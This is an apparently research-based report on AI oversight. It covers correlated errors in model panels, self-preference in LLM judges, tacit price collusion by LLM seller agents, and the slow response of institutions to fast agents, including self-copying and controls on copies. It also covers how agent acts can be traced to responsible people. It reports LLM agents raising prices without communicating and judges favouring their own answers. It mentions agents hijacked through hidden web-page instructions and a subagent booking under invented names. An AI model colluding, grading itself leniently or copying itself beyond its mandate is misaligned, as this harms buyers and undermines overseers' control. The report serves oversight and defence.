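The three strong models from different makers shared more of their errors than the three from Google did, yet they formed the most accurate panel. So the effective number of opinions is a poor guide to accuracy when used alone. Adding five weaker models to the stronger six doubled the effective number of opinions but raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

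Errors in the answer key could explain some of the correlation among the best models. A model that is right 92% of the time makes few mistakes, and a handful of wrong entries in the key would make several accurate models appear to get the same questions wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding false entries barely changed the correlation in a panel of weaker models, but those models make many more mistakes, so the result may not apply to the best ones.

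The evidence is also mixed on whether models from the same maker are more alike. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) finds that models from one family are much more alike than models from different families, but Kohli found only a small difference. The effect of sharing a maker seems to vary with the models and the task, so having different makers is not a reliable sign that models are independent.

### Models judging their own work

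Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and sometimes a model grades its own. Early experiments found that models tended to choose their own answers, but those answers may just have been better. Later experiments therefore focused on cases where the judge's own answer was worse. But a model that couldn't answer a question may also struggle to recognise the right answer, and will then choose its own fairly often by chance.

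Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They repeated four earlier experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. But on a test of general helpfulness, Google's small Gemma 2 model still favoured its own inferior answers by about 23 percentage points over comparable ones from other models.

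Stronger models are not necessarily fairer judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other AI judges had scored as almost equally good. Several of the most capable models could reliably tell good answers from bad ones, yet still clearly favoured their own answers. Having the models assess qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. These results depend on whether the two AI judges scored the answers correctly.

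A model can miss its own mistakes even when it has no preference for its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told who had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. The error that led a model to write a wrong answer may well also lead it to accept that answer when checking.

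This problem extends to related models. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, because the judges marked shared mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. A rule that stops a model from grading itself is therefore too narrow if a closely related model can grade it instead.

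### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without discussing them if each expects the others to do the same, which economists call tacit collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices repeatedly. Each program tried different prices and gradually favoured those that had earned more. Without being told to, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished each other's price cuts with cuts of their own before returning to the higher price.

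Other researchers dispute whether such programs really learn to collude. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that the programs may stop experimenting too early, and that more experimentation brings prices closer to the competitive level. But there is also evidence from real markets, such as Germany, where petrol stations began using pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

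Language models reach high prices faster, partly because they don't have to learn about markets from scratch. In experiments that Lee recounts, Fish and colleagues told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit. Without communicating, the agents soon charged more than competitive prices, and they wrote about avoiding price wars in their plans.

Lee extended this to four sellers, using models from four makers. Each product cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist controlling all four products would have charged 2.05. The sellers saw one another's recent prices but could not communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured what share of a monopolist's extra profit the sellers captured.

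| Sellers | Share of extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

GPT's prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, so its negative result did not help buyers. Mixing models did not reliably lower profits, although the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The high figure for Gemini and Claude together is less certain, because the increase over their separate results is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

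The opening prices show how copies can coordinate without communicating. In every market, Gemini sellers started at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. They lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. After that, they responded to a rival's undercutting with a cut of their own only about a fifth of the time. High prices in these markets therefore seem to depend more on a shared tendency not to compete than on the threat of retaliation. When the other three sellers charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so a more aggressive rival might quickly break the pattern. Lee used each maker's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, and stronger models may behave differently.

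In Keppo, Li and colleagues' *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two copies of an open-weight DeepSeek model charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one copy cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With five sellers, it was 3%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

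### When a shared adviser amounts to an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Neither generally prevents a firm from watching its rivals' prices and independently keeping its own high. If four sellers independently chose Claude and their prices rose as they did in Lee's experiment, a court would struggle to find the agreement that cartel law requires.

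Sellers can still reach an unlawful agreement through a shared adviser. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and asking each to impose minimum ticket prices. The US Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and went along with it. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system used by several travel agencies sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's top court took a similar approach, holding that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it.

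Merely using the same software is a much weaker basis for a case. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court ruled in favour of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to reject its recommendations, and the claimants did not allege that the software passed confidential information between the hotels. Keppo and colleagues think their experiment with unequal data supports the theory behind the US government's case against RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords. That case targeted information sharing among competitors.

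One model advising many rivals is therefore not an agreement in itself. It can become part of one if the rivals know they are following a common plan, promise to accept the model's prices or use it to pool private data. This leaves buyers with little protection when high prices come from habits that the developer trained into the model. In Lee's markets, a law penalising whoever raises prices first would probably fall on Gemini, which tended to set the highest prices, even though Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less.

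### Restoring separate judgement

The measurements above suggest that a regulator should test how often the models proposed for an important panel make the same mistakes, rather than require that the models come from several makers. The test would use cases with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set of examples for this purpose. The regulator would need to repeat the test whenever a maker replaced a model.

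The value of a diverse panel also depends on how it reaches decisions. Suppose a checker misses 10% of frauds, and either of two checkers can send a case for investigation. Adding an identical copy changes nothing, but adding an independent checker that misses 30% of frauds reduces the share that both miss to 3%. It also produces more false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of honest cases, two independent ones flag nearly 10% between them. A weak but different checker is most useful when investigations are cheap and missed frauds are expensive. In a majority vote, though, weak checkers may outvote better ones.

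Reviewers can also work from different information. One agent might check an invoice against the order while another checks it against the delivery record, so that a forged order doesn't mislead both. Differences in information can also make collusion harder, as Keppo and colleagues found when they limited one seller's data. But an auditor with less information may miss more problems. Starting a fresh session is not enough, since Song found no significant difference between reviews in the original conversation and reviews in a new one.

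Panels should record each member's verdict before any discussion. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents scored cases over five rounds while seeing one another's views. The variation between their scores typically fell by half or more, whether the group used one model or several. Agreement after a discussion may therefore reflect conformity and should not count as several independent findings.

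Human members can bring different experience to a panel. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. The estimate is biased in people's favor because it draws votes from the same human answers that determine which verdict counts as correct. It also treats people as interchangeable. Human reviewers should give their opinion before seeing the AI's verdict, because they may otherwise adopt its mistake.

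Disclosure would help a client discover that two apparently separate auditors rely on the same model. Shared origins are not always obvious. Kim and colleagues found that models from Google and the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. For pricing models, confidential disclosure to a regulator may be safer than publication, because sellers who know that their rivals use the same model can more easily predict those rivals' prices.

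Telling agents not to collude is easier than outside enforcement, but it has had mixed results. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) found that outside enforcement reduced collusion among AI-run firms that competed by choosing how much to produce, while a prohibition in their instructions did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that instructions against collusion affected GPT-5 mini. A regulator would therefore do better to monitor prices than to rely on instructions.

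### When copies are an advantage

Two people with the same facts should get the same answer to a benefits claim, whichever official handles it. Copies of a single model may come closer to that ideal than separate officials do, and correcting the model's mistake can fix every later decision. A model that wrongly decides 10% of 1,000 claims makes about as many mistakes as 1,000 independent officials who each decide one claim with the same error rate, but its mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern that an auditor can find.

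The same pattern can leave some people rejected everywhere they apply. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20% received none, and if all the employers used one model, 75% would receive none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figures don't measure unfair rejections. Peng and Garg argue that applicants as a group can benefit when employers agree on whom they want, because employers still fill about the same number of jobs and applicants with several offers can choose the one they prefer.

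Copies may also cooperate more easily. Hadfield and Koh describe games in which agents can read each other's code before acting. Suppose two players would each gain by cheating the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. An agent can follow the rule "cooperate only if the other agent's program is identical to mine". Two copies will then cooperate even if they meet only once, because if one were changed to cheat, their programs would no longer match and the other would cheat too.

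Cooperation between agents is useful when they share a task and everyone affected benefits, as when warehouse robots avoid one another. It is harmful when someone relies on the agents to disagree or compete, as a client relies on an auditor and a buyer relies on rival sellers. Consistency deserves more weight in routine decisions that people can appeal to a reviewer with different blind spots. The case for separate judgement is stronger when a mistake is irreversible or hard to notice, even if separate reviewers sometimes disagree.

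## Institutions that run at human speed

Even fully independent reviewers cannot prevent damage that is complete before they meet. AI agents act faster than the people who supervise them, and this causes three problems. Losses build up before anyone responds. Institutions that serve whoever arrives first reward speed instead of merit. Agents can produce applications, complaints and reports faster than people can read them.

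### Losses that build up during a delay

Suppose an agent goes wrong, through a fault or because somebody has hijacked it, and its operator has to stop every copy. The total loss is roughly

copies × actions per second × response time in seconds × loss per action

Suppose 100 copies of an agent each take 10 actions a second and lose $1 per action. They will lose $600,000 if an institution takes ten minutes to stop them, but only $1,000 if it takes one second.

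The formula treats the number of copies as fixed. If agents can start further copies, the loss grows much faster than the delay. The table compares a constant 100 copies with a group that starts at 100 and doubles every minute.

| Response time | Loss with 100 copies throughout | Loss if copies double every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $1,000 | $1,006 |
| 1 minute | $60,000 | $87,000 |
| 10 minutes | $600,000 | $89 million |

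Response time includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and getting the stop command to every copy. Better alarms help people notice, but an operator who sees a problem at once can still take far too long to act.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software failed at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

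Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old code's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened, orders meant for the new code activated the old code on that server. The old code no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders.

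While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions, and it lost over $460 million. In the formula's terms, it made about 1,500 trades a second for 2,700 seconds and lost an average of about $115 on each.

The firm had warnings. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted almost immediately, but Knight had not connected the limit to one. Its monitoring screen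 did not display the limits either, so whoever was watching had to know them.

Engineers then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old code to run there too. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A firm can disconnect a system before it knows what is wrong. When it is losing an average of $170,000 a second, the business it would miss during a needless interruption would probably cost it less than continuing to trade.

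### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

An automatic pause had worked well two years earlier, at least in one market. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied trading records for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, in *The Flash Crash*. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders and other intermediaries absorbed some of the early sales, but their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

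A target based on volume is dangerous when fast traders resell contracts to one another within seconds. Suppose outside investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm sells 9% of volume, or 900 contracts. If fast traders resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 20,000, the algorithm sells 1,800, even though no additional investor wants to buy. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites work that uses this "hot potato" trading to explain why large sell orders went through so quickly.

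By 2:45:28 p.m. unfilled buy orders in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it did whenever a chain of automatic orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than a set amount (six index points for the E-mini). During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it used each morning. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover, probably because the pause gave buyers time to arrive.

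High-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants.

### How circuit breakers fail

Automatic pauses of this kind are called circuit breakers, and they protect only the market they cover. While the E-mini was recovering, many individual shares and funds kept falling because there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

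A firm's own safety limits can protect it while making the wider market worse. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* recounts that the sudden price change triggered most participants' risk limits, and their systems automatically stopped trading. Some fast traders carried on because their algorithms still predicted a profit. Knight badly needed a stop like this, but if most firms have similar stops, those firms may all withdraw just when the market needs buyers.

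People also have to know that a halt has happened. According to *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013), most participants in the Flash Crash watched only a combined feed of market data, so they did not notice that trading had frozen on some venues.

A trading halt may speed up a fall in prices if traders can see it coming. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a leading index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The rule closed the market twice in its first week, the second time less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended it. Critics blamed the steep falls on investors hurrying to sell before the next halt could lock them in, though prices might have fallen steeply anyway.

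Outside finance, there may be nobody who can order a halt. An exchange can stop its own market because all the trades go through its computers, but the activity of agents that buy, negotiate and send messages across the internet doesn't all go through one system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists a system-wide halt among the open problems for networks of agents. Operators have no forum for agreeing on the rules, and an operator that triggered a halt might lack legal protection.

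### Races that the fastest party wins

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, and the earliest order at a given price trades first. Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when public news raises their value to $10.05. It tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. If nine other firms are equally fast, it cancels in time on average only once in ten attempts and loses $50 each of the other nine times. To cover such losses, it has to sell to everyone at slightly higher prices and buy at slightly lower ones.

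Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the race for speed to flawed market design. A firm that gets slightly faster takes profits from its rivals, who must then spend money to catch up. Ordinary investors gain almost nothing when a price adjusts a few microseconds sooner.

Their remedy is frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then finds the price at which supply meets demand and completes all the trades at that price. Arriving earlier within the interval gives an order no advantage.

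In a continuous market, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster than the market maker wins every race between them. If trades clear every 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only when news arrives in a 100-microsecond window near the end of the interval, which is 0.1% of the time. News in that window leaves the trader enough time to submit an order but the market maker too little time to cancel. Even then, if several fast traders catch the old offer, they have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids push the price towards $10.05, which removes most of the profit.

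Batching might also make markets more stable. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that it would lead traders to post more orders near the current price, making small flash crashes less likely. Budish also signed another letter saying that traders would no longer gain by making their code faster but less robust. Regulators would also have a simpler record to examine, with one state of the market for each interval.

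These races are hard to measure because ordinary market data show the winner of a race but not the orders that arrived too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed attempts, from 43 trading days in 2015 (summarized in the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index, and a race most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

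Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest permitted price step, but together the races cost investors around 0.5 basis points, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. *Quantifying the High Frequency Trading Arms Race* estimates that ending them would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. It also estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, though this figure is less certain because the messages came from a single exchange.

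### Objections to batching

The economist John Cochrane (2014) thought batching might be a good design but asked how it would affect simultaneous orders in different places. A fund might want to buy shares on one exchange and sell a matching futures contract on another. If the two exchanges clear at different moments, the fund may complete one trade and then find that the price of the other has moved. Synchronised clocks would help, but rival exchanges in several countries would have to agree on them.

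The right interval is also hard to choose. In Fricke and Gerig's (2015) model, it depends on how volatile a security is, how heavily people trade it and how closely its value follows other securities. From rough estimates, they put the ideal interval for a typical US stock at 0.2 to 0.9 seconds, at least twice the 0.1 seconds that Budish and colleagues gave as an example. A single interval for a whole exchange would therefore suit some securities better than others.

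Exchanges may also resist the change, since many sell fast connections to traders who want their orders to arrive first. The Taiwan Stock Exchange moved away from batching in March 2020, when it switched from matching orders every few seconds to continuous trading.

Agents can get ahead of people at any institution that handles requests in order of arrival. If a clinic releases 50 appointments at 9 a.m., agents can take all of them before anyone has finished typing a name. The clinic could instead collect requests until noon and draw lots, which would make speed irrelevant as long as each patient could enter only once.

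### When submissions cost almost nothing

Many institutions never had to limit how much people sent them, because writing took effort. Suppose a successful claim pays $1,000, and preparing any claim takes four hours, which a person values at $80 in total. Someone with a 30% chance of success will file, because the claim is worth $300 on average, but someone with a 1% chance won't, because it is worth only $10. If an agent can write the claim for ten cents, even the 1% claim becomes worth filing.

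A modest increase in claims can overwhelm an office that was keeping up. Suppose its staff can review 100 claims a day and receive 90 serious ones. If agents add 60 poor claims a day, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after 30 days a new claim waits 15 working days for review. If the staff avoid a backlog by reading a random 100 of each day's 150 claims, a third of the serious claims go unread.

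The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, has published unusually clear figures on this. It began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. He attributed much of the decline to careless AI-written reports. The figures measure quality as well as volume, but they don't prove that AI caused the whole decline.

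Job applications have also increased. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 a minute on LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier. A weak job market could explain some of that increase. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents searching on everyone's behalf could cause enough congestion to cancel out the benefits of easier search. They also describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" can search an unlimited population of other clones for a match, but represent their owners imperfectly. In the model, when many traits matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on their clones.

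The available data on AI use in courts covers errors in filings more than the number of filings. By November 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases in which a filing contained material AI had made up, such as citations to judgments that don't exist. His list includes only the cases somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how many filings AI helped to write. Even one false citation takes up the time of the judge or opposing lawyer who has to look for it.

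Agencies that invite public comments must also work out who sent them. According to the Los Angeles Times, a campaign used an AI-assisted platform to send a Southern California air-quality agency more than 20,000 comments against proposed rules on gas appliances. The agency's board rejected the rules in June 2025. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written any comment. This does not establish how many of the comments were false or whether they changed any votes.

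### Fees, quotas and closed channels

In the example with the $1,000 claim, a $50 fee would make the claim with a 1% chance of success unprofitable but leave the one with a 30% chance worthwhile. A deposit refunded to successful claimants separates the two even better, because it costs the stronger claimant $35 on average and the weaker one $49.50. But both methods shut out people who cannot spare $50, whatever the merits of their claim. People without lawyers may also have the most to gain from AI help, so a court that raised its fees to deter careless filings could exclude the same people AI had just made able to file.

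Some conferences have tried to charge only authors who submit many papers. In 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence introduced a fee of $100 per paper but exempted papers whose authors had no other submission. A junior researcher with a single paper can still lose the exemption if a co-author has submitted another.

A quota can limit submissions without favouring the wealthy. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year from September 2025, after one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency said few researchers normally exceed six. It can enforce this quota because every application names a researcher it can identify. An anonymous complaints service could not enforce a quota without a way to count the people behind the complaints.

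Institutions can also stop accepting submissions or accept only those that somebody else has checked. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and position papers in that field unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. The rule reduces the work of the server's volunteer moderators, but it adds to the work of other reviewers and delays authors who wanted early readers. The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. This removed the incentive to send careless ones, but it took income from independent researchers, whose work had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. Employers who rely on referrals because they receive too many applications exclude people without contacts, even those who never used AI.

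### Checking an act before it takes effect

People who cannot respond in time can decide in advance and have software apply the decision. Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would do this for AI agents' legal and commercial acts.

An operator first registers an agent as a legal object and links it to an identified person or organisation. The operator then attaches contracts and mandates, written partly in legal language and partly in code, which state what the agent may do, how much it may spend and with whom it may deal. A checkpoint called the legal interlock compares each act with these terms before the act takes effect. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it to another part of the system for a decision or escalate it to the responsible person. If that person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the act described in the request. Blycha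 and colleagues compare the arrangement to an investor setting prices in advance for buying and selling shares, where a trade at those prices is still the investor's decision.

The response time in the harm formula falls to zero for acts that the terms prohibit. Spending caps limit the loss from acts that nobody thought to prohibit. If the 100 copies in the opening example shared a cap of $5,000, they would reach it in five seconds and stop, even if no one noticed a problem.

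To shut down an agent, its operator cancels its credential, which also invalidates the credentials of all agents below it. But someone who has presented an agent as authorised may remain legally bound to a counterparty that does not know the authority has ended. Ordinary notices travel too slowly for an agent that deals with many parties at once, so AULA would send the cancellation directly to the counterparties' interlocks. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislation would have to settle whether a registry entry also counts as notice to outsiders.

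Each check takes time, and measurements of the delay have not yet been published. In a market where races to trade first last 10 microseconds, operators would be under pressure to skip the check. Batch auctions would relieve that pressure. An agent delayed five milliseconds by a check would lose every race in a continuous market, but the delay would rarely matter if trades cleared every 100 milliseconds.

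### Registering every copy

AULA treats copying as another act that the interlock must check. The terms state whether an agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times and on which computers. The system registers each new copy under its creator before the copy's first act. It also gives the copy a credential with no more authority than the creator's. The creator's interlock blocks requests from an unregistered copy. Blycha and colleagues want the operator to settle these rules in advance because agents copy themselves too fast for anyone to decide each time.

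A limit on each copy does not limit the group's total. A thousand copies that may each spend $1,000 can together spend $1 million, so AULA adds a mandate that sets limits for the whole group.

Copies could also flood the responsible person with approval requests. AULA therefore limits the rate of requests from the group as a whole and bars agents from approving requests from copies they have made. If requests exceed the limit, the interlock narrows the agents' authority or suspends further copying until the person has caught up. This protects the person, but a rival might deliberately provoke doubtful cases until an operator's agents lose some of their authority.

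Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware without registering it. Banks and shops that use AULA would refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but it could still trade with everybody else. The protection therefore depends on how many institutions take part, and there is no evidence yet on how many would be enough. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations that compare the harm agents cause with and without AULA, but have not reported results. They also say that AULA prevents certain failures, but describe this as a design claim that still needs a formal specification.

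### What rules written in advance leave out

A precise rule can still fail to cover the conduct that matters. Blycha and colleagues use the legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an agent that makes an online business profitable through dubious practices. A spending cap and a list of approved customers would not stop the agent from misleading those customers about prices. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when an objective omits something its designer cares about, the best solution often pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. A capable agent under pressure to raise profits may therefore do so in ways its terms don't mention.

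The drafter could add a broad standard, such as a ban on misleading customers, and have an AI evaluator apply it to each act. That covers more cases but reintroduces errors of judgement, and the evaluator may miss the same problems the agent misses. Blycha and colleagues also plan to train software on the responsible person's past decisions. This software could restrict an agent but never expand its authority, so a mistake might block legitimate business but could not permit anything the terms prohibit.

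Doubtful cases can still go to a person, but people who review many requests get tired and start to approve them by reflex. AULA records who approved each act, which makes careless reviewers accountable but doesn't improve their reviews.

When two companies' agents deal with each other, their interlocks may also reach different verdicts on the same act. AULA normally detects the mismatch only after the act. The companies can require both interlocks to approve certain acts first, but they have to decide in advance which acts are important enough to require this.

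Knight Capital also had rules written in advance. Several of its systems checked customers' orders for errors, but only before the orders reached the router that failed. A cap on prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had. In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

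## Tracing an agent's act to a responsible person

When an agent causes harm despite its controls, the people harmed need to find somebody who can explain what happened and pay for the damage. A thin identity links the agent's act to such a person or organisation. Arbel and colleagues want the link to lead to the humans best able to control the agent. Nobody can bring a claim against those humans without knowing who they are, although the link does not settle whether they are liable.

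### Following one act back

Suppose an event organiser asks an AI assistant to arrange dinner for 240 people on Saturday. The assistant, which a software company sells as a planning service, starts several subagents. One of them makes 60 reservations for four at a single restaurant, under invented names. The assistant then finds and books a hotel that can seat the whole group, but nobody cancels the reservations. The restaurant turns other customers away and loses $6,000.

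The restaurant starts with 60 entries in its booking system and has to work back to the organiser.

| Link | Record that would establish it | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| From the booking to the instance | The restaurant's log, with a signature that only this instance could make | Many agents share one key, or the log holds only an internet address |
| From the instance to its parent agent | A record of which agent started which, and for what task | The instance has ended, and each company's log covers only its own part |
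| From the parent agent to the deployer | A certificate or register entry that names the company | The agent supplied its own name, or somebody runs an open-weight model privately |
| From the deployer to the user | Account details and the user's instructions | The account details are false, or the company has deleted the instructions |

An internet address is poor evidence because it can change and several users may share it. A login token, which lets software into an account without a password, is better. But Chan and colleagues point out that each token works for only one service. Tokens therefore can't connect what an agent did at a restaurant with what it did at a hotel, or connect a subagent with the agent that created it.

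Tracing often fails at the first step because users give agents their own passwords. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that the log then shows that an employee's account opened a file, but not whether the employee or an agent did so. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, that sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common. The account holder is easy to identify but may be unable to prove that the agent acted alone.

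Long chains are fragile even when each record is fairly reliable. If a request passes through five companies, and each has an independent 90% chance of still having its part of the record, the restaurant can follow the whole chain only 59% of the time. The surviving records may also be hard to match. Otsuka and colleagues describe this problem in the Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting agents to tools. Each tool keeps its own log, and a tool call doesn't include a reference to the user consent that justified it.

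### Agent IDs and certificates

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an agent ID, an idea they developed earlier in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). The ID is at minimum a unique identifier, but it can also hold certificates and a link to the person or company responsible. If a subagent's ID pointed to its parent, the restaurant could see that all 60 reservations came from one job. It could then block that job without blocking every customer of the planning service.

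An ID number alone would be easy to fake, so the agent has to prove that the ID is its own by signing messages with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Many systems rely instead on bearer tokens, which admit whoever presents them. Otsuka and colleagues describe a safer kind of token, which is useless without the secret key. The agent must sign each request, and the signature covers the time and the address of the service, so a thief cannot reuse the signature elsewhere.

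Copying an agent can defeat this protection, because a copy that has the secret key can sign exactly as the original does. A valid signature proves that the signer had the key, but not that it had a right to it. One remedy is for the hosting system to check which process is requesting a certificate, and on which machine, before issuing a short-lived one. A copy on another computer would fail the check. The issuer's own key then becomes the most valuable thing to steal. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), foreign attackers once used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for US government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

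Certificates can add claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and whether a person reviews its actions. Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate should state only what somebody can feasibly know. It may be difficult, for example, to say anything useful about whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. Certifiers can also be careless. The company TRUSTe certified the privacy policies of websites but often did no checking. Certificates that are easy to get appeal most to those with something to hide, and a 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

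Even an accurate certificate gives little information about what the agent will do next. One design that Otsuka and colleagues review includes a hash of the model in the agent's ID, so that any change to the model makes the ID invalid. A valid ID therefore shows that the model is the one the issuer registered. But the same weights can produce different actions from the same input, and an attacker can redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. The subagent that made the 60 reservations could have had a valid ID, an up-to-date certificate and an unaltered model.

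### Signed delegation

An ID shows which agent is acting, but the restaurant also needs to know whom the agent is acting for and what it may do. The agent can present its own credential with the user's token and receive an "on-behalf-of" token that names both the agent and the user. The restaurant can then tell the organiser's assistant from the organiser herself.

This works for a single step, but a subagent needs a further grant from its parent. The organiser might sign a statement that the assistant may book one venue and spend up to $12,000. The assistant would then sign a second statement that the subagent may make one reservation and spend nothing. The restaurant's software would check both signatures and confirm that the second grant is no wider than the first. These checks would have prevented the harm as well as making it traceable, because the restaurant would have refused the second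 reservation.

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for chains like this. No widely used token format carries the whole chain, and services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software at the restaurant may not be able to tell whether "reserve tables" is narrower than "plan an event". A signed chain also proves only that the act was permitted. If the assistant had carelessly allowed 60 reservations, every signature would still have been valid.

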